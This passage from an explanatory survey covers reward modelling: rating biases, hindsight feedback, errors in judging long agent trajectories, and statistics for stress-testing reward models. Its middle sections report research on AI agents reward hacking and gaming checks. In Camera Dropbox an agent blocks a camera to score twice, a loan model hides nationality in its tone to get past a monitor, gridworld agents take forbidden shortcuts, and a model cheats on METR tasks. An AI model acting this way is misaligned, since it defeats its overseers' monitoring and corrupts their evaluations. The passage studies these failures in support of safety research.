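The team then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. The method partly explains this contrast,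 because the researchers identify these last two kinds of harm largely through expressions of regret. But the contrast also fits the distinction between foresight and hindsight, since users rated harmful conversations lower when they had noticed the harm.

Users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative reply, so the data can't show that they would have preferred a distorting reply to a more careful one. People who confide in a chatbot may be more grateful for any answer. But the same pattern appeared across different subjects, so the choice of subject is less likely to explain it.

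A reward model trained directly on these ratings would therefore probably favour some harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a different one, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model for best-of-n sampling. The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as n grew. The reward model was less biased towards such replies than the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not protect against them either. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

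### When immediate ratings are good enough

Anderson and colleagues argue for training on long-term outcomes, but accept that immediate ratings still work well when people can judge success on the spot, for example when they want clear explanations or working code. If the customer in the television example could look up the feature during the conversation, their belief would be correct, and the foresight and hindsight values would be the same. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, so many chatbot uses may be of this kind, although code can also have faults that appear later.

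Immediate ratings can be informative even when people can't check the facts, provided the chatbot is honest. In the study with 200 participants, immediate ratings were clearly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly correlated for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Training on the ratings seems to have removed the correlation that made them useful. A developer who validates ratings on an honest model and then trains on them could therefore be relying on a correlation that training will weaken.

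Later ratings also have drawbacks. They arrive slowly, many users never give them, and they depend on luck and other events in the meantime. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, because it is hard to tell which reply in which conversation contributed to an outcome weeks later. Training then tends to follow the most plentiful signal, usually the immediate rating.

### Asking again later

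*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate the same conversation twice. It looks for conversations on nine subjects that often lead to a decision, such as shopping, travel and job applications, and asks for a first rating straight away. It then monitors the user's Gmail for a message that might show what happened next, such as a booking confirmation. The message must be on the same subject as the conversation, and more than half of the distinct words in the two combined must appear in both. When BITE finds a match, it shows the user the original conversation and asks for a second rating. It also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time in between, which otherwise stays on the user's computer.

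Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the second rating differed from the first on a five-point scale.

| Quality | Rose | Fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
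| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five average ratings worsened, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The data come from only eight people, and most of the conversations were about homework. No comparison group gave a second rating without a related email, so being asked again could explain some of the decline. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree. About two-thirds of the accuracy ratings didn't change, which supports the case for immediate feedback.

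The interviews explain what the first rating missed better than the averages do. One participant lowered her rating after she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that it no longer applied. Nothing in the original reply would have revealed the mistake. Another participant raised his ratings after reading several research papers on the subject, so later information can also correct a rating that was too low.

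BITE is a research prototype, and its designers don't use the ratings to train a model. An email is only a rough sign that something happened, and the extension misses conversations on phones. A developer could start by collecting second ratings for a small sample of conversations to find the subjects on which first ratings are unreliable. Immediate ratings would still be useful for the other subjects.

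Anderson and colleagues want developers to go further and offer an optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Developers would measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it. The proposal is untested, and developers would still have to decide how long to wait before measuring an outcome, which is difficult. Asking about regret after two days would have caught the outdated workplace policy, but it would probably miss the effects of relying on a chatbot for every personal decision for months.

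## What happens to a reward signal over long tasks?

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Researchers call the full record of these steps a trajectory. Over a long trajectory, small errors in the reward can add up, judges have more to read, and the agent can combine steps that each look harmless into a plan that earns reward without completing the task.

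### When errors add up and when they cancel

Suppose the reward for each step is wrong by at most ε, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The error in the total reward is then at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total error can reach 1, but only if every error has the same sign. If the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, they mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Training weakens this cancellation because an agent learns to take steps whose reward is too high.

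Errors can also cancel when they affect all trajectories equally. If a judge adds 0.01 to every step, two trajectories of 100 steps both gain 1 point (without discounting), and their order stays the same. But a trajectory of 200 steps gains 2 points, so the same error favours an agent that takes longer. One way to avoid this is to award points for progress and take the same points away when the agent undoes it. The total then depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so an agent earns nothing by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same file.

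Judges that mark each step as right or wrong face a similar problem. If a judge is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it marks every step correctly in only about 13% of 200-step trajectories (0.99²⁰⁰). Raising that to 90% would require 99.95% accuracy per step. Real errors probably cluster, which would increase the share of trajectories judged perfectly. For example, a judge that got a fifth of the steps wrong in one trajectory out of twenty, and made no errors in the rest, would still be right on 99% of steps but would judge 95% of trajectories perfectly.

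### Scoring the outcome or the steps

A developer can avoid judging each of 200 steps by scoring only the final result. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests how well judges of computer-operating agents can label both whether the whole task succeeded and whether each step was correct.

An outcome score doesn't show which step caused a failure. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find that step, the median trajectory had between 51 and 257.5 steps, depending on the data source. The original mistake came a median of 24 to 186 steps before the end. If training penalises every step of a failed trajectory equally, it also penalises the good steps before the mistake and any sensible attempts to recover from it. These errors average out over many attempts, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute.

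Step scores locate mistakes more precisely, but the judge has to predict whether a step will turn out to be useful, which may be harder than recognising a correct result. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as judges of how other models keep notes while working through a long text in pieces. The judges chose consistently when only one of two attempts reached the right answer, but when both did and only the quality of the notes differed, they often favoured whichever attempt came first.

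The accuracy figures are more mixed than this suggests. In tests on long conversations with one note-keeping system, 12 of the 13 judges were more accurate when the outcomes differed. With a second system, 9 of the 13 were more accurate when only the notes differed. The second system adds a topic tag to each note, and such tags helped judges in a separate test. The format of the record may therefore matter as much as whether the judge looks at steps or outcomes.

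### How accurate are judges of long trajectories?

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which agents use software tools. Panels of language models labelled the better trajectory in each pair, and two people checked 291 of the pairs. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, agreed with the labels 70.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.2% for the best conventional reward model, Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The table shows accuracy on the four groups of planning tasks.

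| Planning tasks | Average length (tokens) | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, easy | 1,186 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| One turn, hard | 4,340 | 74.7% | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| Several turns, easy | 3,405 | 68.4% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Several turns, hard | 6,523 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 65.0% |

Judges' accuracy in comparing pairs of trajectories was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. GPT-5 was one of them, although it was the best judge on a separate set of safety refusals. Language models that read both trajectories together declined most steeply, while reward models that score one trajectory at a time declined more gradually. The longer tasks were also harder, so these results can't show how much of the drop is due to length. The group above 32,000 tokens probably contains few pairs, because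 the longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000.

Tang and colleagues have more data on long inputs, with 349 of their 2,400 comparisons at about 128,000 tokens. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 74.8% of the time over all lengths. Most of the judges in their length analysis stayed above 50% accuracy up to 64,000 tokens, but many became inconsistent beyond 32,000 when the researchers swapped the order of the two attempts. All the judges accept inputs of at least 128,000 tokens, yet Llama-3.3-70B did very badly at 64,000 and 128,000, so a model that can read a long trajectory can't necessarily judge it.

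An agent could easily exploit some of the mistakes that judges made in Plan-RewardBench. The judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They also gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything. If each extra call raises the score a little, training will lengthen trajectories, just as the constant error of 0.01 per step would. The judges also tended to overlook a safety violation after a long series of harmless, successful turns.

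One remedy is to let the judge investigate using tool calls. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, makes more calls when it judges longer trajectories. But the number of calls grows only slowly with length, so the system probably examines each step of a long trajectory less closely.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Even an accurate judge of single steps may miss a harmful plan that spans several. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. An agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, and the strategy includes at least two steps that are each necessary for that reward but not enough on their own.

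In one example, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and earn a point for each.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises the expected value of

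r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

The second box counts towards the value of blocking the camera, so the agent learns to block it. Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), maximises only

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. If blocking the camera takes five extra steps, the agent loses 0.05 points and gets no credit for the second box. An overseer who sees no use in these steps won't approve of them, so the agent has no reason to learn them. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the steps as cheating. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

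The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Tests earned reward for being correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it wrote better code.

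In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hid nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality changed this model's decisions but not the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

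*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports Camera Dropbox results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

All three settings are artificial, and the two with language models have only two steps. The model in the programming task was also told to act as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it. The results show that MONA can prevent multi-step reward hacking, but not how often such hacking would occur in a realistic long task.

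### The cost of relying on approval

An agent trained with MONA will miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Expert players thought the move was a blunder until it helped win the game. An overseer wouldn't have approved of it, so MONA probably wouldn't have taught it. Because of this limitation, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They expect the trade-off to change when people can no longer reliably detect reward hacking.

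MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checks for each expected input and returns the stored answer. So developers have to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

Errors in the approval can add up as well. Suppose the approval and the immediate reward together estimate the long-term value of each action, with an error of at most ε. The action with the highest estimate is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, and over a long task the total loss can reach

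2ε/(1 − γ),

or 2 points with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up later rewards through earlier steps, but it doesn't make the overseer's small mistakes harmless.

An experiment in Camera Dropbox tested the effect of poor foresight by adding noise to an ideal approval signal. With more noise, the agent needed to plan over more steps to complete the task, but planning over too many steps brought the cheating back. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without cheating, but a developer would have to find that number.

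Approval that depends on actual outcomes can undo the benefit entirely. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model decide on each rewritten application, and used the result as approval for the rewriting. The agent learned to put the applicant's nationality into the tone of the text, because the frozen model responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues see a danger in hindsight feedback, the remedy for misleading shopping advice described earlier, because it also rewards any hidden strategy that produces a good-looking outcome.

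Heath tested using a learned model to supply the approval. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat. Heath trained this version for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so more training might improve its performance or bring the cheating back.

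### Would a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

MONA limits the time horizon used in training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that developers will need some limit on a sufficiently capable agent if it pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues start from two baselines. A robot with an untrained neural network will fall over, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit it, which would probably be disastrous for people. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold V between these two baselines.

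Their main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the designer's objective must contain to keep performance at V or above. It needs at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))] bits.

Here q is the average result of pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages.

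If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. The factor 1/p makes the total much larger, because the designer has to fix the objective before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a billion turns out to be possible, the objective has to identify about a billion good outcomes for one of them to be available, so the designer would need to supply about 2.3 billion bits.

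That is only about 290 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent at an electricity company, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. But the part in square brackets depends on how rare good outcomes are, and identifying a good outcome may take far less information than describing it completely. If one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is good, picking out a good one takes about 1,000 bits, however long its full description is. Without much better estimates of p and q, the theorem therefore doesn't establish that the required information is out of reach.

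The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, although real reward models generalise. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a reward, with p as the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. A broader group, such as all outcomes in which the power stays on, might be reachable in almost any environment, so the requirement would shrink to a few bits. But some of those outcomes could be terrible for other reasons, so they wouldn't all share a reward. The most important open question about this argument is probably how much a designer can rely on generalisation.

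The paper also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible score, and that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues propose that designers instead keep correcting the objective as they watch the agent. They also note that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, so it doesn't explicitly maximise an objective in use. The paper offers informal examples rather than a proof for the claim that a capable agent with an arbitrary objective would cause a disaster.

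A third theorem supports limiting capability. It adds a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to policies chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. The theorem shows that, however little information the designer can provide, some combination of objective and optimisation strength will do better than those policies. But it doesn't tell a developer how to find that combination, and the improvement could be tiny. It also doesn't show that the developer's own objective would work, since the earlier theorems on regret include proxies that do harm even at a small KL divergence. The claim in the paper's abstract that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is stronger than what the theorem shows.

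### Language-model agents in simple grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested how language models behave when the reward they receive differs from the intended one. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments, into text. The agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. The table shows average results for two 2025 models that had no training on these tasks.

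| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there to punish it. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows, but GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth over one arrow. An agent could also earn a high hidden reward without understanding the task. In Safe Interruptibility, an agent should not avoid a tile that may switch it off. The Qwen model walked into the tile because it had misidentified the tile as an object to collect.

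The prompts didn't tell the models what the task was, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, closing more than half of its gap to the Thinking version, which received no such instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause, but this result suggests that instructions matter a good deal.

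They then trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden reward ended near zero because they had learned to move back and forth. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models found an easy source of points before they completed a lap. Another reason may be that laps score only slightly higher, since the Thinking model completed them and received an observed reward of only 24. In that case, more exploration may not help. Subtracting points for moving backwards would remove the incentive to go back and forth.

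Crediting individual steps instead of whole trajectories made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation, the two environments for which the paper reports a comparison. It reports none for Boat Race, where the researchers thought whole-trajectory credit made the problem worse. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. A stronger bonus for varied output made training collapse.

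The study offers little evidence that more capable agents do more harm. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward was near zero for the smallest models, about 10 in the better runs with 7 billion parameters, and about 25 with 14 billion. The gap between observed and hidden reward was about 15 points at both larger sizes. The largest model still took the shortcut, but it also did more of what the designers wanted. These models are far less capable than the agents in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, so the results don't contradict it.

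### When the scoring rule decides the result

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable an agent is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, or how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

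Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and passes the other three by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon, the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, is therefore below this length under the first rule and above it under the other two. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the time horizon by a lot. A developer who trains an agent on automatic test results faces the same choice, and counting every pass as a success would reward the three attempts that cheated.

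## How can degradation be measured on stress distributions?

A stress distribution is a set of test inputs chosen or reweighted to expose failures that don't appear on ordinary test data. To measure how much a reward model degrades on one, a developer states the conditions of use, builds inputs that match them, checks that the preference labels still hold, chooses a measure, and compares the result with a baseline on the same items. A mistake at any step can make a sound reward model look weak or hide a real fault.

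### Building the test

Suppose the shopping assistant's reward model was trained on English conversations about televisions, and its developers expect 90% of traffic to be English questions about televisions, 8% English questions about laptops, and 2% questions in French. Their statement of the conditions of use should include these shares and what the score is for, such as best-of-n sampling or filtering replies by a fixed threshold.

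Developers can collect new test pairs or alter the pairs they already have. To test a reward model in French, for example, they could collect real French questions or translate their English pairs. Real questions reflect what French customers ask, but they also differ from the English ones in subject and difficulty, so lower accuracy might not be due to the language. Translation changes only the language and lets developers compare each altered pair with its original, but translated questions may not read like what French customers write. A careful test would include both kinds of pairs.

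Altering a response can make its label wrong. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, rewrote responses in several ways to test reward models, and this problem appears in two of their published examples. In one, the original answer correctly works out that if a month begins on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday. In the other, replacing words with synonyms corrected a mistake by changing "roast beef" to pork in a description of a Danish pork dish. A reward model that changed its preference after either edit might be right to do so.

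Even a few wrong labels distort measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model is 90% accurate and altering the pairs makes 5% of the labels wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. Its measured accuracy falls to 86% even if its true accuracy is still 90%. People should therefore relabel a random sample of the altered pairs without seeing the original labels. If they find no errors among 100 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

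### Averages, worst groups and reweighted traffic

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the altered ones. It describes one change at a time, so to summarise performance over all the conditions of use, developers also need to decide how much weight to give each condition.

Suppose the reward model is right on 92% of pairs about televisions, 80% of pairs about laptops and 40% of pairs in French. Weighted by traffic, its average accuracy is

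0.90 × 92% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 40% = 90%.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any group, here 40% for the French customers. Their result barely affects the average, but it alone sets the worst-group figure, which would stay at 40% even if accuracy on televisions fell to 50%.

Between these two lies the worst case over bounded reweightings. Let q be a group's expected share of traffic and A the accuracy on that group. The developer allows each share to grow by at most a factor of c, and looks for the new shares w that give the lowest average:

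worst-case accuracy = lowest value of Σ w·A, where each w is between 0 and c·q and the w add up to 1.

The worst-case risk is the error rate, or 1 minus this accuracy. With c = 5, French can grow to 10% of traffic and laptops to 40%, which leaves 50% for televisions. Average accuracy is then 4 + 32 + 46 = 82%, so the worst-case risk is 18%.

| Largest growth allowed (c) | Televisions | Laptops | French | Worst-case accuracy |
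|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 88% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The result for c = 5 is also the average accuracy on the hardest fifth of the traffic, which consists of all the French questions, all the laptop questions and enough television questions to make up 20%. Developers who want the reward model to work even when the hardest tenth of its traffic becomes all of its traffic can therefore set c to 10.

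The result depends on the kind of limit as well as its size. The total-variation limit described earlier, at ρ = 0.2, lets 20 percentage points of traffic move from televisions to French. French then grows from 2% to 22% of traffic, and the average falls to 79.6%. A limit on growth protects small groups less, because a group that starts at 2% cannot exceed 10% when c is 5.

Developers should also apply the reweighting to groups rather than single pairs. If the weight of any pair could grow fivefold, the worst case would put half the weight on the 10% of pairs that a model with 90% accuracy gets wrong. Every such model would score 50%, so the measure would add no information beyond the average. But the choice of groups limits what the test can find. If the model is right about French questions on price but wrong about those on picture quality, a single group for French will hide the difference.

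### How many pairs does a test need?

Suppose a reward model gets 80% of 400 ordinary pairs right and 75% of 400 different pairs from a stress distribution. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/400 + 0.75 × 0.25/400) = 2.9 percentage points.

The five-point fall is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. A developer would need nearly 1,100 pairs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

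Matched items can reduce this number a lot. If the same 400 pairs appear in both conditions, only those on which the model's verdict changes matter. Let b be the number that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The fall is then about

(b − c)/√(b + c)

standard errors from zero, which is the basis of McNemar's test. If 30 pairs go from right to wrong and 10 go the other way, accuracy again falls from 80% to 75%, but the fall is now 3.2 standard errors. With changes in these proportions, about 310 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Pairing helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between one set of items and another. If the original and altered results for each pair were unrelated, 80 pairs would change one way and 60 the other, and the result would again be 1.7 standard errors.

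In the legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward*, 320 questions were answered before and after training. Of these, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a difference of more than 11 standard errors. The model sampled its answers at random both times, so some answers would probably have changed without training. Running the original model twice would show how many. This problem doesn't arise with a reward model that gives the same response the same score every time.

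Small groups need larger samples than random sampling gives them. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from the shopping assistant's traffic would contain about 20 in French, so the 40% accuracy would have a standard error of 11 points. Deliberately drawing 400 French pairs would cut this to about 2.4 points, and the developer could still weight each group by its share of traffic when calculating the average.

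Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards when there are many groups, because the group with the lowest score has probably scored below its true accuracy by chance. If 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 50 pairs from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 69%. A developer can avoid this bias by retesting the apparent worst group on fresh pairs.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

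A reward model can weaken without changing any of its verdicts. Suppose the better response leads by 2.0 points before an alteration and by 0.2 afterwards. Accuracy is the same, but under the Bradley–Terry model the predicted preference has fallen from 88% to 55%, and a slightly larger disturbance could reverse it. Reward Auditor looks for such losses. For each pair, it calculates

ΔM = confidence in the better response before the alteration − confidence after it.

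It then divides the average of ΔM by the standard deviation of ΔM to get an effect size. An effect size of 0.5 means the average loss of confidence is half as large as the typical variation between pairs.

The next question is whether the loss is systematic or a product of the particular pairs in the test. If the alteration made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" would be interchangeable, and a loss of 10 points on some pair would be as likely as a gain of 10. Zang and colleagues therefore flip the sign of each ΔM at random, recalculate the test statistic, and repeat this B times. If k of the B random versions are at least as extreme as the real result, the p-value is

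p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 999 repetitions and four such versions, p is 0.005. The researchers chose this method, called a paired permutation test, over the standard t-test because the changes in confidence were often far from normally distributed. They declare a reward model unsuitable for a condition only if the p-value is small and the effect size is above a margin the user sets, so that a trivial loss on a large test set doesn't count as a failure.

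Testing a reward model on many alterations raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, even if the model has no weakness. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Given L p-values, it finds the largest k for which the k smallest are all at or below αk/L, where α is the target share, and flags those k results. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the others are above 0.2. With α = 5%, the limit is 0.020 for four results and 0.025 for five, so the procedure flags four.

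Zang and colleagues adapt this to groups of alterations. They divide each limit by the estimated probability that a test in that group reflects no real effect. If half the tests in a group probably reflect real effects, the limit for the fifth result doubles to 0.050 and the procedure flags it too. This finds more weaknesses, but the theoretical guarantee against false alarms is weak when there are few tests. For ten tests with a 5% target, the theorem's upper bound on the expected share of false alarms is never below about 39%, though the actual share may be much lower.

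### What Reward Auditor found

The researchers audited 26 reward models with ten alterations, five to the prompt and five to the responses. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant loss of confidence on the chat part of RM-Bench.

| Alteration | Part changed | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
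| Random username added | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link added | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer version | Responses | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |
| Translation with more structure and detail | Responses | 11 |

Of the 260 combinations, 107 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 at the 5% level. These results show at least one weakness in 22 of the 26 models, though the paper's text gives a slightly lower share of 80.7%. Changes to responses did more damage than changes to prompts, mainly because of synonyms and translation. Some of the losses from synonyms could be reasonable reactions to changes in meaning, as in the pork dish example. Translation combined with extra structure affected only half as many models as translation alone, perhaps because many reward models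 favour structured answers.

The results varied widely by subject. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, 113 of the 260 combinations were significant, compared with 28 in mathematics and 16 in code. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones. Effect sizes as low as 0.09 were significant in mathematics, so a less sensitive test doesn't explain the small number there. But if a model was close to guessing before the alteration, its confidence can't fall much, so readers should consider these results alongside each model's original accuracy.

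Results for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 show why related tests should be read together. The model had no significant weakness on code. On harmless prompts, adding a random username lowered its confidence in the helpful answer, with an effect size of 0.87. On prompts that the assistant should refuse, the same username raised its confidence in the refusal, with an effect size of −0.89. Reward Auditor flags only drops in confidence, so it counts the second result as a pass. Together, the two results suggest that the username pushed the model towards favouring refusals on both kinds of prompt.

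Developers might save work by testing only a few alterations, since models that were robust to changes in prompts also tended to be robust to changes in responses. The strength of this relationship depended on the subject. The rank correlation was 0.90 for prompts that should be refused, 0.47 for chat and 0.38 for mathematics, where it wasn't statistically significant. Results also depend on the starting pairs, as the same alterations exposed more weaknesses when applied to the chat part of RewardBench than to the chat part of RM-Bench.

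Confidence has its own drawback, because it depends on the scale of the scores. If a lead falls from 8 points to 4, confidence barely moves, from 99.97% to 98.2%. If all the scores are divided by four, the same fall is from 2 points to 1, and confidence drops from 88% to 73%. Using an effect size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so poor calibration can still make one reward model look sturdier than another. Changes in confidence also agreed poorly with changes in accuracy across the 26 models, with rank correlations from −0.50 to 0.67 depending on the alteration and the subject, so a developer should report both.

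### Distances between reward functions

The measures so far use pairs of responses. If the true reward is available as a function, as in a simulation or an experiment with a gold model, one can compare it with the proxy directly. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because two reward functions can have very different values and still rank all policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which adds

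γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. The agent that gains points for progress and loses them when it undoes its work, described earlier, receives this kind of addition.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and turns this into a distance:

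EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as a pseudometric, meaning two functions with different values can have a distance of zero.

For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, shaping amounts to adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes it. Suppose a question about televisions and a question about laptops each have three replies, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A reward model scores the television replies 5, 4 and 3 and the laptop replies 1, 0 and −1. The raw correlation between the scores and the true rewards is 0.38, which gives a distance of 0.56. Once the averages are subtracted, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

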